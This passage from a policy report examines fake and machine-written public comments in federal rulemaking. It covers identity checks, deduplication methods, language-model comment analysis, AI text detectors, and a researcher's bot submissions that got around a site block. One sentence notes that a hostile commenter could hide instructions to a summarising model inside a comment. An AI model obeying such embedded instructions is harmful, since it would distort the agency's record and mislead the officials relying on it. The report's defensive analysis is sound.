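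With such a system, the California student could have filed as many comments as before, but all 7.7 million would have carried the same code. The lead generators would have had to recruit real people, because a stolen address list doesn't contain the secrets tied to people's credentials. They might have recruited some by offering gift cards for the use of a credential, as some companies did for contact details. The 2017 campaign paid about 50 cents per comment. A holder can also give the credential to an AI agent and let it write the comments.

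Because the credential is anonymous, a holder could still sign a comment with a neighbour's name unless the system also checked names. The issuer is the weak point, since it decides who gets a credential and must avoid giving anyone two. If several issuers operate independently, a person may collect one from each. A government issuer might exclude the same people who lack the documents for a login. World, co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, scans people's irises instead of checking documents, but in 2024 Spain's data protection agency ordered it to stop collecting that data. Neither Regulations.gov nor the FCC accepts such credentials, so their value for public comment is so far theoretical.

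The table compares the checks as they would work on a web form. None of the checks stops a person from sending machine-written text in their own name.

| Check | One program filing in bulk | Invented people | Real people's names without consent | Whom it tends to exclude |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rate limit, keyed access | Slows it | Lets through | Lets through, but leaves a trail | Small groups that cannot register |
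| CAPTCHA | Stops crude scripts | Lets through | Lets through | Some disabled people; users of AI assistants |
| Confirmation email | Slows it | Slows, if disposable addresses are blocked | Stops it only where the victim's own address is given | People without email |
| Address matching | Lets through if the list is real | Stops most | Lets through | People who have moved or are on no register |
| Login or electronic identity with identity check | Stops most | Stops most | Stops most | People without documents; foreigners; people who fear exposure |
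| Personhood credential | Shows it as one person | Limits to one per holder | Lets through unless names are also checked | People whom no issuer accepts |

### Why some commenters need to stay anonymous

Regulations.gov deliberately lets people comment anonymously, although this weakens its defences against machine-generated submissions. An agency that proposes a safety rule for refineries would like to hear from workers who know which valves fail. Agencies generally publish comments in searchable form, and those workers may lose their jobs if their employer finds what they wrote. A veteran who describes an abortion in a comment on the Veterans Affairs proposal has equally good reasons to leave out her name, as does an immigrant without legal status who writes about working conditions on a farm.

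Officials heard these concerns when they first considered stricter checks. One expert, Wijesinghe, told Nextgov that "it's a personal choice to reveal your identity or not" and that people had "very valid reasons" for their choice. At a GSA public meeting on mass and fake comments in January 2020, speakers worried that it would be too hard for interested citizens to prove they were legitimate. One warned against cracking down on "something that's completely normal, permissible, constitutionally valid", according to Federal Times' *Can the government stop fake comments on its rules without alienating citizens?* (2020).

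The constitutional argument rests mainly on *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995). The commission had fined Margaret McIntyre $100 for handing out unsigned leaflets against a school tax, because state law required a name on campaign literature. The Supreme Court struck the law down as applied to her, holding that the First Amendment protects anonymous political speech. A comment to an agency is also political speech, so a rule that refused all unnamed comments would likely face a legal challenge.

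Petition signatures have weaker protection. In *Doe v. Reed* (2010), signers of a Washington State referendum petition tried to stop the state from releasing their names. The Court held, eight to one, that disclosing signatures does not generally violate the First Amendment, because the state has an interest in detecting fraud and mistakes. Signers who could show a reasonable probability of threats or harassment might still win an exception. The petition had legal force, since enough signatures would put a law to a public vote. On that reasoning, a government can demand more from a person whose signature helps trigger a legal process than from one who offers information.

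A government can also verify people without exposing them. European Citizens' Initiative signatures go to national authorities for checking, not onto a public list. According to GSA, Regulations.gov never publishes a commenter's email address, street address or phone number, although each agency decides whether to show names. This protects people from employers and neighbours, but it is less reassuring to someone who fears the government itself, and officials can't resolve that fear with a privacy notice.

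### Real names or none

A policy between open access and compulsory identification fits the law on comments better than either. It lets commenters give their real name or no name, but not someone else's, so it rules out only comments that misstate their source.

Regulations.gov already has half of this arrangement. Commenters choose whether to file as an individual, as an organisation or anonymously, but nobody checks the names of those who file as individuals. GSA could add the other half by publishing only the text of a comment until the person confirmed the name on it.

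It is hard to decide what should count as confirmation. Requiring a click on an emailed link would catch cases like Media Bridge's, where the filer used the victim's own email address, but not an impersonator with a separate mailbox. An identity check would catch nearly all impersonators, and the people it normally excludes could still comment anonymously. But it would also push many ordinary supporters into the anonymous category, because few people will photograph their driving licence to sign a form letter.

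A workable compromise would be to require the email link for every named comment and make the identity check optional. The check would matter most to people whose argument depends on who they are, such as the dialysis clinic manager. Staff could treat an unverified claim of first-hand experience as they would any anonymous tip, and look for other evidence that it is true.

An arrangement like this would not prevent floods of comments. Someone could still file a million anonymous ones, subject to any rate limit and CAPTCHA on the site. But they would be less useful to a sponsor, since a million unsigned comments would not have given the broadband industry the show of public support it was paying for.

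Writers who use an invented name to protect themselves would have to give it up and tick the anonymous box instead, which would be a small loss. Advocacy groups would lose more because they would have to persuade each supporter to open another email, and groups with the least experienced supporters would probably lose the most. An agency could reduce these losses by accepting confirmations for some weeks after the comment period closes.

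Failing any of these checks can justify withholding a name or leaving a comment out of a tally, but the agency still has no reason to leave the comment unread. The same is true when an audit message goes unanswered.

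## Grouping copies and rewordings, and extracting arguments

After the comment period closes, staff must sort the comments before answering them, which is slow in a large docket. For one sample rule from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, sorting took more than 1,000 hours, about half a year of one person's work, according to *Increasing Efficiency in Rule Making with Natural Language Processing*. An agency may give one answer to many letters that make the same point, so software that finds those letters can save much of this time. Some tools compare the letters' wording, others compare their meaning, and newer ones use a language model to list the arguments in each letter.

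### Comparing texts word by word

Deduplication, the oldest of these methods, looks for shared wording:

1. Clean the texts by removing punctuation, capital letters and signatures, so that two copies signed by different people still match.
2. Split each text into overlapping word sequences. With sequences of three words, "this rule would hurt farmers" becomes "this rule would", "rule would hurt" and "would hurt farmers".
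3. For each pair of texts, divide the number of sequences that appear in both by the number that appear in either. The result, called Jaccard similarity, runs from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical).
4. Set a threshold and treat pairs above it as near-duplicates.
5. Join the near-duplicates into groups.
6. Read one comment from each group and record how many others it contains.

The sentence "The proposed rule would raise heating costs for families in our county" has 12 words and therefore 10 three-word sequences. If a second writer changes "heating" to "energy", the 3 sequences containing that word change and the other 7 stay the same. Together, the two versions contain 13 different sequences, 7 of which appear in both. A third writer might make the same complaint by writing "People here will pay more to keep warm if this goes through."

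| Second text | Sequences shared | Different sequences in total | Similarity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact copy | 10 | 10 | 1.00 |
| One middle word changed | 7 | 13 | 0.54 |
| Full rewording | 0 | 20 | 0.00 |

Changing one word lowers the similarity much less in a long letter than in a short comment. For a text of *n* words and sequences of *k* words, changing one word near the middle leaves a similarity of (*n* − 2*k* + 1) / (*n* + 1). That is 7/13 for the twelve-word sentence and 295/301, or 0.98, for a letter of 300 words. A threshold of 0.8 would therefore catch the edited letter but miss the edited sentence. Short comments need a lower threshold or a quick check by a person.

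The mail-merge letters of 2017 were harder to group with this method because their wording varied throughout. If a program changes every fifth word of a long letter, only two in five sequences stay the same and similarity falls to 0.25.

Agency staff can run this kind of comparison in the Federal Docket Management System, whose deduplication tool lets them set how similar two comments must be to be grouped. A high setting groups copies and lightly edited letters. A low setting also groups letters written from a template, but starts to include unrelated letters that quote the same passage of the proposal. The right setting depends on the docket, so staff should try several and read some of the pairs just above and below each one. The CDO Council, a body of federal chief data officers, also ran a pilot with the Department of Agriculture (USDA), the EPA, the FCC and others to develop comment-analysis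 software that any agency could use.

Software that joins every pair of similar letters can end up with one huge group whose members make different points, because letter A may resemble B, and B may resemble C, although A and C have little in common. Comparing each letter with the one staff will read for the group avoids this.

Comparing every pair also becomes impractical. A docket of 20,000 comments has about 200 million pairs, and the FCC's 22 million comments had about 240 trillion. A technique called MinHash lets the software compare short lists of numbers instead of whole texts. It uses a function to turn each word sequence in a comment into an arbitrary number, keeps only the smallest, and repeats this with other functions to build the list. For each function, the chance that two comments have the same smallest number equals their Jaccard similarity. With 100 functions, the two versions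 of the heating sentence would agree on about 54 numbers. The software can skip pairs whose lists have nothing in common.

Grouping copies can save a lot of work. In *All Public Voices Are Equal, But Are Some More Equal Than Others*, Kim, Janssen and colleagues (2026) collected 9,438 comments from two dockets, one on environmental reviews and one on repealing greenhouse gas standards. They set aside 6,923 of them (73 percent) as near-duplicates.

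### Ten-word matching on the payday loan rule

The political scientist Devin Judge-Lord uses longer sequences and keeps more information about each match. His software marks every word in a comment that belongs to a ten-word sequence that also appears in another comment or in the proposal itself. People writing independently rarely use the same ten words in a row, so a match is good evidence that both texts come from one source.

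The software separately measures how much of each text appears in the other. If a supporter adds a paragraph about her own loan to a form letter of the same length, all of the form letter appears in her comment, but only half of her comment appears in the form letter. Staff can then read the half she wrote.

Judge-Lord demonstrated the method on 50 attachments from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's docket on payday loans. One attachment was several pages of the proposal, but only 80 percent of its sequences matched because text extracted from a PDF contains errors. Two others were the same email uploaded twice. A university policy brief shared 24 words with the proposal, all from the titles of two studies that both documents cited. A careless analyst could have mistaken that overlap for coordination, but removing text that also appears in the proposal would prevent this.

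Another run of attachments all matched each other in whole or in part, and most of them came from a campaign by a company called Access Financial. The letters were handwritten, and the software mainly matched their printed header and footer. The printed form shows that one organiser supplied the paper, but the customers wrote their own messages on it, so reading one comment per group would have missed the other messages. A safer rule is to read one letter in full and then the unmatched words in all the others.

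Long sequences are also fragile. The twelve-word sentence about heating costs contains only three ten-word sequences, and changing "heating" breaks all of them.

### Rewordings and independent agreement

A language model can rewrite a letter 10,000 times with a different structure, order and set of examples each time. Lowering the similarity threshold does not help, because a full rewording may share no sequences of text with the original, and a threshold of zero would put the whole docket in one group.

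Word matching is still the right place to start, because campaigns keep sending copies. It would have grouped the pipeline emails to Forsyth County immediately. But officials notice the campaigns that reword badly, so the shortage of known cases is weak evidence of how many campaigns reword well.

The usual way to find rewordings is to group comments by meaning. An embedding model turns each comment into a list of several hundred numbers, and it is trained to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. Software compares two lists, *a* and *b*, by their cosine similarity, (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖), which is close to 1 when they point in nearly the same direction. Kao's analysis of the net neutrality docket was an early example of this approach. With a modern model, "raise heating costs" and "pay more to keep warm" should get similar lists.

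Embeddings are better at detecting a shared topic than a shared position. Kim and colleagues, who used embeddings to compare summaries with original comments, note that the measure does not test whether one text follows logically from the other. A letter saying that the rule will raise heating bills could easily end up in the same group as one saying that it won't. Staff should therefore separate supporters from opponents before grouping.

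Grouping by meaning also creates a new error by merging people who agree independently. Suppose a contractor files 5,000 machine-written letters about heating bills, and 300 residents write about the same worry without having heard of the campaign. All these letters will fall into the same group because they mean much the same thing. If staff read only one letter from the group, they may miss a resident whose heat pump failed during a power cut. They may also dismiss the 300 residents as part of the campaign.

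The remedy is to keep two separate sets of groups, one for shared text and one for shared arguments. Shared text is evidence of a common source, though it does not show who authorised the letters. Shared arguments show only that people agree, or that someone has made it look as if they do. Grouping by argument helps staff organise their reading and draft one reply, but they need other evidence to find out whether a campaign was involved, such as upload records or replies from a sample of the people named. How much weight to give a group is a separate decision.

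### Listing the arguments

The law asks agencies to answer points, so a list of points is more useful to them than a list of similar letters. Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026), in *DOCKET*, have applied this approach on the largest scale so far. Their dataset holds 42.3 million comments from 44 agencies between 2016 and 2026. Their software works as follows:

1. It groups near-identical comments with MinHash.
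2. A language model reads one comment from each group and lists its claims. A claim is a specific statement about something the rule does or might do.
3. The software matches each claim to the provision it concerns, and to any reply in the final rule.

This produced 13.6 million claims. If a campaign reworded one letter 10,000 times, the same method should reduce the letters to a handful of claims repeated 10,000 times. The method also groups strangers who make the same claim, but it does not treat their comments as copies.

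The matching in step 3 is difficult. Embeddings alone scored 0.49 out of 1 on F1, which combines the share of true matches found with the share of reported matches that are correct. Adding a second model that reads both texts together raised the score to 0.69, and a language model then judged the uncertain pairs. The net neutrality proceeding provided an unusually good outside test because the FCC had cited individual comments by number in its responses. The software recovered 88 percent of the roughly 1,200 links that another scholar had traced from those citations.

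That still leaves 12 percent missing, and some material is lost earlier. Only about 71 percent of the comments yielded usable text, partly because the software could not read some PDFs. Engineers, companies and law firms tend to send their most detailed material as attachments, so an agency should have people check every file the software cannot read. The software also reads only one comment per group, so it can miss a claim that one supporter added to a form letter.

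Losing such claims would matter because agencies use comments. Spangher and colleagues found that final rules directly adopted wording from 11 percent of matched comments on provisions that agencies modified, and 26 percent of those on provisions they added. Human reviewers, working blind, agreed with 80 percent of these labels. Nearly one in ten comments from individuals was technical, so specialist points don't come only from organisations.

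Listing arguments also shifts some of the staff's work from reading to verifying. If a model invents a different closed clinic or failed boiler for every letter, each letter adds a factual claim that staff would have to check.

For the benchmark that accompanies the dataset, Spangher and colleagues gave five models the proposals from 558 dockets and asked how each rule should change, rather than asking for summaries. Depending on the model and setup, roughly 18 to 30 percent of the models' claims matched something a real commenter had said, but their style and framing matched far more often. The models agreed most with government and industry commenters and least with labour unions. Five percent of GPT-5 mini's claims opposed a proposal outright, compared with 30 percent of human claims.

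A model summarising comments might also favour the procedural points a lawyer would raise, as Spangher and colleagues worry, but the benchmark is weak evidence for this because a summariser is given the comments. The claims GPT-5 generated matched real ones more often, 25 percent against 18, when it could look up facts from other public comments. The benchmark is more relevant to mass machine-written submissions, because letters that a model writes from the proposal alone are likely to sound like public comments but leave out much of what the affected people would have said.

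### How reliably models read a docket

Spangher and colleagues count at least seven federal agencies that report using AI to help analyse comments. The tools include the Justice Department's Docketscope, which looks for duplicate or computer-generated comments and picks out substantive arguments. HHS's *Using Generative AI for Stance Analysis of Public Comments* describes how the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) uses generative AI to judge whether a commenter supports or opposes a proposal.

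The best-described case is from another part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which runs Head Start, the federal preschool programme for low-income families. According to HHS's *Analyzing Public Comments on Proposed Rule*, a language model split the comments on a Head Start proposal into segments and tagged each by topic, sentiment and intent, such as a question or suggestion. Policy experts had chosen most of the topics. The model also drafted a summary for each topic, and Office of Head Start specialists reviewed the comments by topic and refined the drafts.

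Tagging segments made sense because one letter can raise several points. But HHS, which retired the system in February 2024, gives no accuracy figures in its public inventory of AI uses, so the case illustrates a careful procedure without showing how well it worked.

In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,260 comments on a proposed USDA rule about which foods shops must stock to accept food stamps. They asked each model to state whether a comment supported the rule and to name its main argument in one or two words. They repeated this with five versions of the instructions.

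The models identified positions well, with average accuracy between 93 and 96 percent on 150 comments that people had also labelled. They agreed much less on what the comments were about. Even after the researchers merged labels with similar meanings, all four models chose the same main argument for only 18 comments, or 1.4 percent. For 78 percent of the comments, they gave three or four different answers.

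Much of this disagreement comes from the task, because a label of a few words cannot cover a letter that makes three arguments. A convenience store worker wrote, among other things, that the stocking requirements would leave perishable food to spoil. One model labeled the letter "inventory waste", another "small store burden", and two others "small business impact". All the labels are defensible, but only "inventory waste" would lead an official to the factual claim about spoilage.

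Najera and colleagues then gave the models a list of 17 categories drawn up by nutrition researchers. Full agreement rose to 30 percent of comments, but accuracy on the categories ranged from 41 to 70 percent across models. The study covers one docket, and a single person's reading can be wrong too. Still, it suggests that a tool's accuracy on support and opposition, the easiest thing to measure, is a poor guide to whether it has found the arguments.

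Disagreement between models can also help staff decide which comments to read first. For 266 comments, 21 percent of the docket, the models using the fixed list either split three or four ways or disagreed about the commenter's position. Staff could start by reading those in full. They could not assume that the models were right about the other 79 percent, since several models can make the same mistake.

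Kim and colleagues tested whether models treat commenters equally. They took 182 comments, removed every clue to the writer's identity, and added a name and an occupation. The 16 names were chosen to suggest different races and genders, and the two occupations were financial analyst and street vendor. Eight models from four companies summarised each version, along with versions containing spelling mistakes, producing more than 106,000 summaries.

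Gender had no effect, and the effects of race were inconsistent and seemed to depend on particular names. Spelling mistakes made almost no difference. Occupation had a small but consistent effect. Summaries of comments attributed to a street vendor were about 1 percent less similar to the original, and their language was 0.7 school grades simpler. The size of the gap varied between model providers.

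Part of the gap may come from the labels themselves, because the readability formula counts syllables and "financial analyst" has three more than "street vendor". Mentioning the occupation once in an 80-word summary shifts the result by about 0.4 of a grade. The evidence therefore does not show that models drop a street vendor's arguments. An agency could run the study's test on its own system before using it. FedRAMP, the federal security certification for cloud services, doesn't cover fairness or accuracy.

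Agencies could avoid the problem by hiding names and occupations from the model, but Kim and colleagues found that automatic removal made so many mistakes that people had to check every comment. Hiding these details would also remove relevant experience, such as a dialysis clinic manager's 20 years on the job.

Summarizing whole dockets introduces further errors. The Stanford working paper *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* warns that models can underrepresent minority views and give different results depending on the order of the comments. Staff can easily test for order effects by shuffling the comments and running the summary again. The same paper found that models are unreliable judges of such summaries, so people have to do some of the checking. A hostile commenter could also hide instructions to the model inside a comment. Processing each comment separately would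 at least keep those instructions from affecting how the model handles the others.

Newer models will probably miss fewer points than the ones in these studies. An agency can measure how often its model misses points by having staff list the points in a random sample of comments without seeing the model's list, then comparing the two. If the model missed nothing in a sample of 300 comments, it could still be missing points in as many as 1.2 percent of all comments, or about 240 in a docket of 20,000.

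### What a missed comment costs in court

If a summary leaves out a significant comment, nobody at the agency will answer it, and a court can strike down the rule for that omission alone. The agency could not defend itself by blaming the software, just as it could not blame a contractor for losing a comment.

Some critics go further and argue that people must consider the comments themselves. *Don't Believe the Hype* (Skerry, 2026), a memo for Public Citizen, which opposes any use of AI in rulemaking, quotes lawyers who think the Administrative Procedure Act can plausibly be read to require substantive human involvement. That interpretation is not settled, but the duty to respond to comments has grown gradually, as Levin describes in *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments*, so courts could adapt it to agencies that use software instead of staff to read comments. Congress may also step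 in. Skerry notes that a House bill, H.R. 67, would add AI to the tools that agencies may use on mass comments.

In October 2025 the National Student Legal Defense Network sued the Education Department to find out how much it uses AI in rulemaking, after the department appeared to have used it to review and answer comments. Former federal officials have warned that courts may overturn rules made with such tools, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report. One difficulty it describes is that agencies must show reasoned decisions, but nobody can generally explain how an AI system reached its conclusions.

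This is a serious problem if the agency relies on the model's conclusion, but a much smaller one if the model only points to a passage that someone then reads. One person interviewed by Erickson (2026) for a presentation on AI in environmental management refuses to let AI read the letters and report what they contain, and instead uses it "as kind of like an indexing tool". An official can check an index entry by opening the comment, without knowing how the model found it, if the software attaches the exact quotation and the comment's number to every claim it lists. Staff also have to look for arguments the index missed, by checking the random sample and reading long technical submissions themselves. Keeping the instructions, model version and results would let the agency show a court what it did.

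Agencies have little common guidance on this work. The Administrative Conference's new project on processing public comments is meant to supply some. According to Notice & Comment, it will look at how agencies receive, publish, analyse and respond to comments, how they use contractors, and how they buy and use AI and other tools. The consultants' fees are capped at $25,000. Their report will go to a committee and then to the full Conference, which expects to consider it in December 2027 or June 2028.

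## Testing whether a text was written by a machine

Some agencies would like to know who wrote the comments they receive, although software can group comments or list their arguments without that information. In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that some agencies were considering systems to screen out comments that AI may have generated, according to Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026). Such a system has to recognise machine-written text, and the agency needs a good reason to treat that text differently.

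### Two early experiments

Max Weiss ran the first well-known test in 2019, on the Idaho Medicaid proposal. *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites* describes how he further trained the smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on 18,896 comments about similar proposals in 17 other states. From about 2,000 comments it produced, he picked the 1,001 most coherent and relevant, and a script submitted them over four days. They made up 55 percent of the 1,810 comments on the docket. The site seems to have blocked his address after 897 submissions, so the script sent the rest through servers in Seattle and Frankfurt. He put the cost at under $100.

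Weiss then asked people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to tell the bot's comments from the others. He kept the 108 who passed a practice round with obvious cases. Each judged 20 comments from a pool of 50 by the bot and 50 by other commenters. They were right 49.63 percent of the time, about the rate expected from random guessing.

In Weiss's test, readers answered "bot" for 31 percent of the bot's comments and 33 percent of the real ones, so their answers did not help identify who had written a comment. Typos, stray capitals and a leftover "Insert Comment Here" from a form probably made real comments look artificial. No reader suspected the bot's comment that began "As a physician and health educator".

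Weiss's readers spent an average of 13.5 seconds on each comment, at a time when few people had seen much machine-written text. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (Atkinson and O'Bryan, 2026) cites research showing that people who often use ChatGPT for writing are good at recognising AI text. But the machine-written comments in Weiss's study came from a model that is very weak by today's standards.

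In 2020 the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner ran a similar test on state legislators, which they describe in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*. Students wrote left-leaning and right-leaning letters on six issues, and GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, wrote new letters based on theirs. The researchers sent 32,398 emails to about 7,200 legislators and counted the replies, assuming that a busy office would not answer a clearly robotic message.

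Offices answered 17.3 percent of the human-written emails and 15.4 percent of the AI-written ones, according to Gothamist's *Politicians can’t tell the difference between AI chatbots and human constituents*. The researchers found no significant difference on gun control, health and education. On policing, reproductive rights and taxes, offices answered the AI-written emails less often, by about four percentage points.

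With so many emails, the overall gap in replies is probably not due to chance, so some offices may have noticed something odd, such as the email that began "My name is Rebecca Johnson, and I am a single father". However, the experiment measured only replies, and an office may answer an email it has doubts about. Offices also ignored more than four in five emails of both kinds.

### How detectors work

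An AI text detector is software that estimates whether a language model wrote a text. Some detectors measure how predictable the text is. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing from the words most likely to come next, so its text tends to contain fewer surprising words than a person's. The detector uses its own language model to calculate the probability *p* of each word given the words before it. For a text of *n* words, the average surprise is −(1/*n*) × Σ ln *p*. The average is 1.4 if every word has a probability of one in four, and 3.0 if every word has a probability of one in twenty. The detector flags texts whose average surprise is below a threshold.

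People who rely on common words and set phrases also score low. This probably helps explain why some detectors are biased against people writing in a second language, a problem Atkinson and O'Bryan note in the research. A form letter full of stock phrases could be wrongly flagged for the same reason.

Watermarking requires the cooperation of the company that runs the model. At each step, the model favours words from a secret half of its vocabulary, and that half changes throughout the text. In 200 words, a person would use about 100 from the favoured halves, give or take 7. The chance of a person using 140 or more is less than one in a million. Kreps and Kriner hoped in 2023 that watermarks would let officials filter their mail. But a campaign can choose a model that adds no watermark, or use one to rewrite watermarked text.

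Most commercial detectors are classifiers trained on large collections of human and machine text. OpenAI withdrew its classifier in July 2023 because of its limited accuracy, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. Pangram, a newer product, splits a document into overlapping passages, classifies each one and reports the share that looks machine-written.

The best evidence on false alarms comes from text that predates chatbots. Atkinson and O'Bryan, whose work Pangram partly funded, ran Pangram's detector on more than 3,000 documents from US and Chinese government sources, and it flagged almost nothing from 2021. The Pew Research Center ran an open version of the detector on a large sample of web pages. Of the pages from January 2021, it flagged 1.09 percent on .com sites and 0.41 percent on .gov sites. Some of those pages may have contained machine-written text, so the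 true false-alarm rates could be lower.

Individual verdicts are less reliable than these rates suggest. When the Pew Research Center ran 62,370 pages through both the open version and Pangram's commercial model, the two agreed on 96 percent of them, but mostly on pages they both judged human-written. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement after allowing for chance, was 0.61, according to Pew. If the two models flagged about the same number of pages as machine-written, this implies that they agreed on only about half of the pages that at least one of them flagged.

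Short texts are harder to classify because they give a detector less text to analyze, and some tests leave out anything under 100 words. That would exclude many campaign letters. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) found that in AI-related dockets, form comments shorter than two pages had a median length of 113 words.

### Measurements of real dockets

The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Isn't Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)* (2026) reports the results of running Pangram on every comment in two FCC proceedings, one about replacing old telephone networks with internet-based ones (61 comments) and one about satellite licensing (83 comments). Pangram classified 131 of the 144 comments (91 percent) as fully human-written and two as fully AI-generated, and found some signs of AI in the other 11.

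The satellite company Embratel filed one of those 11. Pangram found almost no sign of AI in the opening sections, which covered foreign ownership and licensing milestones, but rated most of the later, more routine sections as probably AI-generated. The institute infers that lawyers wrote the core of the filing and used AI to draft the rest, much as they might have used a template.

These results suggest that few professional filers in these two proceedings were using a language model to write whole comments, unless they were evading the detector. Even the two "fully AI" results are uncertain, because a 1 percent false-alarm rate would normally produce one or two wrong flags among 144 comments. The results are also weak evidence about mass campaigns, because both dockets were small and their commenters were mainly companies, trade groups and advocacy organisations. The institute points out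 that flooding is more likely where a large number of comments can pass for grassroots support.

A docket with more comments from individuals gave a very different result. Lambert (2026), in *30% of Public Feedback on Higher Education Act Changes*, reports on 1,124 comments to the Education Department about student aid. Lambert left out 417 comments that were under 100 words, and the detector flagged 215 of the other 707, or 30 percent. Lambert works for Originality.ai, the company that sells the detector, and gives no error rate for this docket. Still, the detector would have had to misjudge nearly a third of human writers for the docket to contain no AI text. Counting every short comment as human-written gives a more cautious figure of 19 percent.

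Lambert also argues that the topics most important to policy attracted the most AI text. Her evidence is that 84 percent of the flagged comments mentioned eligibility, but she does not say how many of the human-written comments did. The flagged comments were also longer, averaging 250 words compared with 185, so they had more room to mention any topic.

Some commenters disclose that they used AI. A 2023 Internal Revenue Service (IRS) proposal on digital assets drew 44,821 comments, and GAO's *Tax Regulations* (2026) reports that members of the public said they had used AI to write some of them. IRS officials told GAO that they had no way to identify AI-written comments without such a disclosure.

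### Why a good detector is often wrong

Suppose an agency receives 10,000 comments, of which AI wrote 200. Its detector catches 95 percent of AI-written comments and wrongly flags 1 percent of human-written ones. It will flag 190 AI-written comments and 98 human-written ones, so 34 percent of the flagged comments are human-written. The reliability of a flag depends on how common AI text is in the docket, which is known as the base-rate problem.

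If π is the share of comments that AI wrote, *s* is the share of those that the detector catches and *f* is its false-alarm rate, then the chance that a flagged comment is AI-written is *s*π / (*s*π + *f*(1 − π)). The table applies this formula to other dockets of 10,000 comments. Its second row uses a detector that is 90 percent accurate, roughly the accuracy that Kreps and Kriner reported for the best research tools in 2023.

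| AI-written comments | Detector catches | Detector wrongly flags | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 95% | 1% | 190 | 98 | 34% |
| 200 | 90% | 10% | 180 | 980 | 84% |
| 20 | 95% | 1% | 19 | 100 | 84% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 1% | 2,850 | 70 | 2% |

The same detector can estimate the total number of AI-written comments much better than it can identify individual ones. If it flags a share *F* of the docket, the estimated share of AI-written comments is (*F* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*). In the first row of the table, that is (0.0288 − 0.01) / (0.95 − 0.01), or 2 percent, which matches the true share. When AI text is rare, the estimate depends heavily on the false-alarm rate *f*. If that rate were actually 2 percent instead of 1 percent, the same 288 flags would imply about 95 AI-written comments instead of 200.

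An agency can measure the false-alarm rate by running the detector on similar comments it received before late 2022, when ChatGPT came out. It should use its own comments, because a rate measured on web pages may not apply to letters about fishing quotas. The error rate matters less for the student aid docket, where about a quarter of the 707 comments would be AI-written even if the detector caught only 90 percent of AI text and wrongly flagged 10 percent of human comments.

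AI text is becoming more common. According to the Pew Research Center, in July 2026 more than a third of sampled web pages published since ChatGPT's release showed signs of AI authorship. If comments follow the same trend, a comment flagged as machine-written will more often be machine-written, but the flag will be weaker evidence that anything is wrong with it.

### Whether it matters who wrote the words

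A cook who speaks little English might know that a proposed ventilation rule will not work in a small kitchen. She could explain the problem to a chatbot in Spanish, have it write a clear letter in English, read the letter in translation, and send it. A perfect detector would flag the letter as machine-written, even though the objection is hers.

*Robotic rulemaking*, a 2023 Brookings essay, argues that AI tools could help people organise their views into comments. Organised interests know what a persuasive comment looks like and most people don't, so this help could narrow the gap. The Brennan Center makes a similar point about people who lack the time or confidence to comment.

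A model may add a statistic or a study that does not exist, and a commenter in a hurry may sign the letter without noticing. A person who supplies only an opinion is also likely to get a generic letter. Spangher and colleagues found that 60 percent of the claims GPT-5 mini made about proposed rules were procedural, compared with 16 percent of human claims. Only 0.8 percent drew on experience, compared with 5.8 percent for humans. If the cook had asked for "a letter against the ventilation rule", the agency would probably not have learned about her kitchen.

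IRS officials told GAO that AI also adds to the work of reviewing comments, because it writes a different comment for each person even when they all make the same point. For the digital assets rule, though, they said they had enough staff and that the number of comments had not substantially changed the timetable. An essay in the Yale Journal on Regulation raises the broader concern that the law may be wrong to treat writing as a sign of intellectual engagement now that drafting is so easy.

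A detector does not measure whether a comment is true. One of Weiss's comments began "I have been a social worker for over 35 years in ID", which was false because no such social worker had sent it. It would have been just as misleading if Weiss had typed it himself. The cook's letter would be flagged even though it was true. Detectors may also catch the wrong people, because a contractor paid to deceive an agency has a reason to rewrite its letters until they pass, and the cook does not.

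### What to do with a flag

A flag gives staff a reason to check a comment. They could start with flagged comments whose factual claims could change the rule, and find out whether a cited study exists or whether a clinic that a commenter says has closed ever opened. They also need to check important claims in unflagged comments, so the flag affects only the order of their work.

Flags are more informative about batches than about single comments. If 400 of the 500 comments from one source are flagged and the false-alarm rate is 1 percent, false alarms would explain only about five of the flags, so a model almost certainly wrote most of the batch. The people named on the comments may still have approved every one, so staff should ask a random sample of them whether they did.

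A detector's flag is not a ground for rejecting a comment. *Robotic rulemaking* points out that the Administrative Procedure Act requires only that a commenter be a "person", whoever or whatever drafted the text, and questions whether it would be fair to read flagged comments more sceptically. The Brennan Center thinks only a highly accurate screening tool would be likely to satisfy the Act. In the example of 10,000 comments, rejecting every flagged comment would discard 98 written by humans and any letters like the cook's among the other 190. The agency would leave any significant points in them unanswered. IRS officials told GAO that they must consider unique comments whether or not AI generated them.

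In July 2026, GAO recommended that the IRS set up procedures to identify, document and handle mass comments, including those written with AI. The recommendation remains open. The Administrative Conference had already advised agencies in 2021 to flag computer-generated comments. An agency that follows this advice should keep its flags in internal files. A public "AI-written" label next to a person's name would be wrong about a third of the time in the example, and could discourage people who need help with writing from commenting. Atkinson and O'Bryan advise anyone publishing detector results to emphasise uncertainty and overall trends instead of making confident claims about single documents.

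## Deciding how much the number of submissions should count

After staff have grouped the comments and listed the arguments, they still have to decide whether it matters how many people made each argument. The Administrative Procedure Act gives a majority of commenters no power, but it doesn't forbid agencies from considering what the majority said. The Senate investigators who examined fake comments in 2019 asked Congress to settle the question.

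### The arguments about volume

Some people would give the number of submissions no weight because they see the purpose of a comment process as collecting information. An agency setting a limit on arsenic in drinking water needs to know how many cancers each possible limit would prevent, and 10,000 letters do not change that figure. Statutes also set the factors agencies consider, and public preference is rarely the only one. Regulations.gov likewise tells commenters that the process is not a vote.

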